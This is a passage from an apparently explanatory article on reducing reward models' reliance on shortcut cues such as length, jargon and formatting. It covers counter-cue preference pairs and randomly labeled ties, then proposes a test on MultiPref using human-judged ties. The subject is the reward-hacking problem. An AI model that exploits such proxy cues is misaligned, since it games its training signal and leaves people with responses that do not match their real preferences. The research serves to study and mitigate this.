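Another option is to build pairs in which the worse response has more of the cue, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they retrained a reward model. Each such pair pushes harder against the shortcut than a randomly labeled tie does. The push is about six times as strong when the model favours the response with more of the cue by a margin of 0.41, and about twice as strong when the margin is 3. But the developer has to know which cue to target, and too many such pairs can make the model penalise the cue, much as some reward models now penalise length. Randomly labeled ties don't have this effect on average, because they stop pushing when the margin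 is zero. They can also reduce reliance on cues that nobody has identified, if the tied responses happen to differ in them.

### A test with human ties

Neither paper on tie training used pairs that people had judged to be ties. The language models were small, the researchers controlled the cues, and the only reward models they trained scored artificial data. Moya and colleagues reply that they needed this control to test the theory, because quality and cues are entangled in real preference data. They call tests on natural data an important next step.

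MultiPref would be a good dataset to start with because it already contains pairs that most annotators called ties, and reward models often score one response in these pairs well above the other. An experimenter could train one reward model without these pairs, a second with random labels on them, and a third with the annotators' recorded preferences. The experimenter could then test the models on pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, which differ mainly in one cue and come with human judgments, to see whether the random labels bring the model's use of length, jargon or formatting closer to people's.
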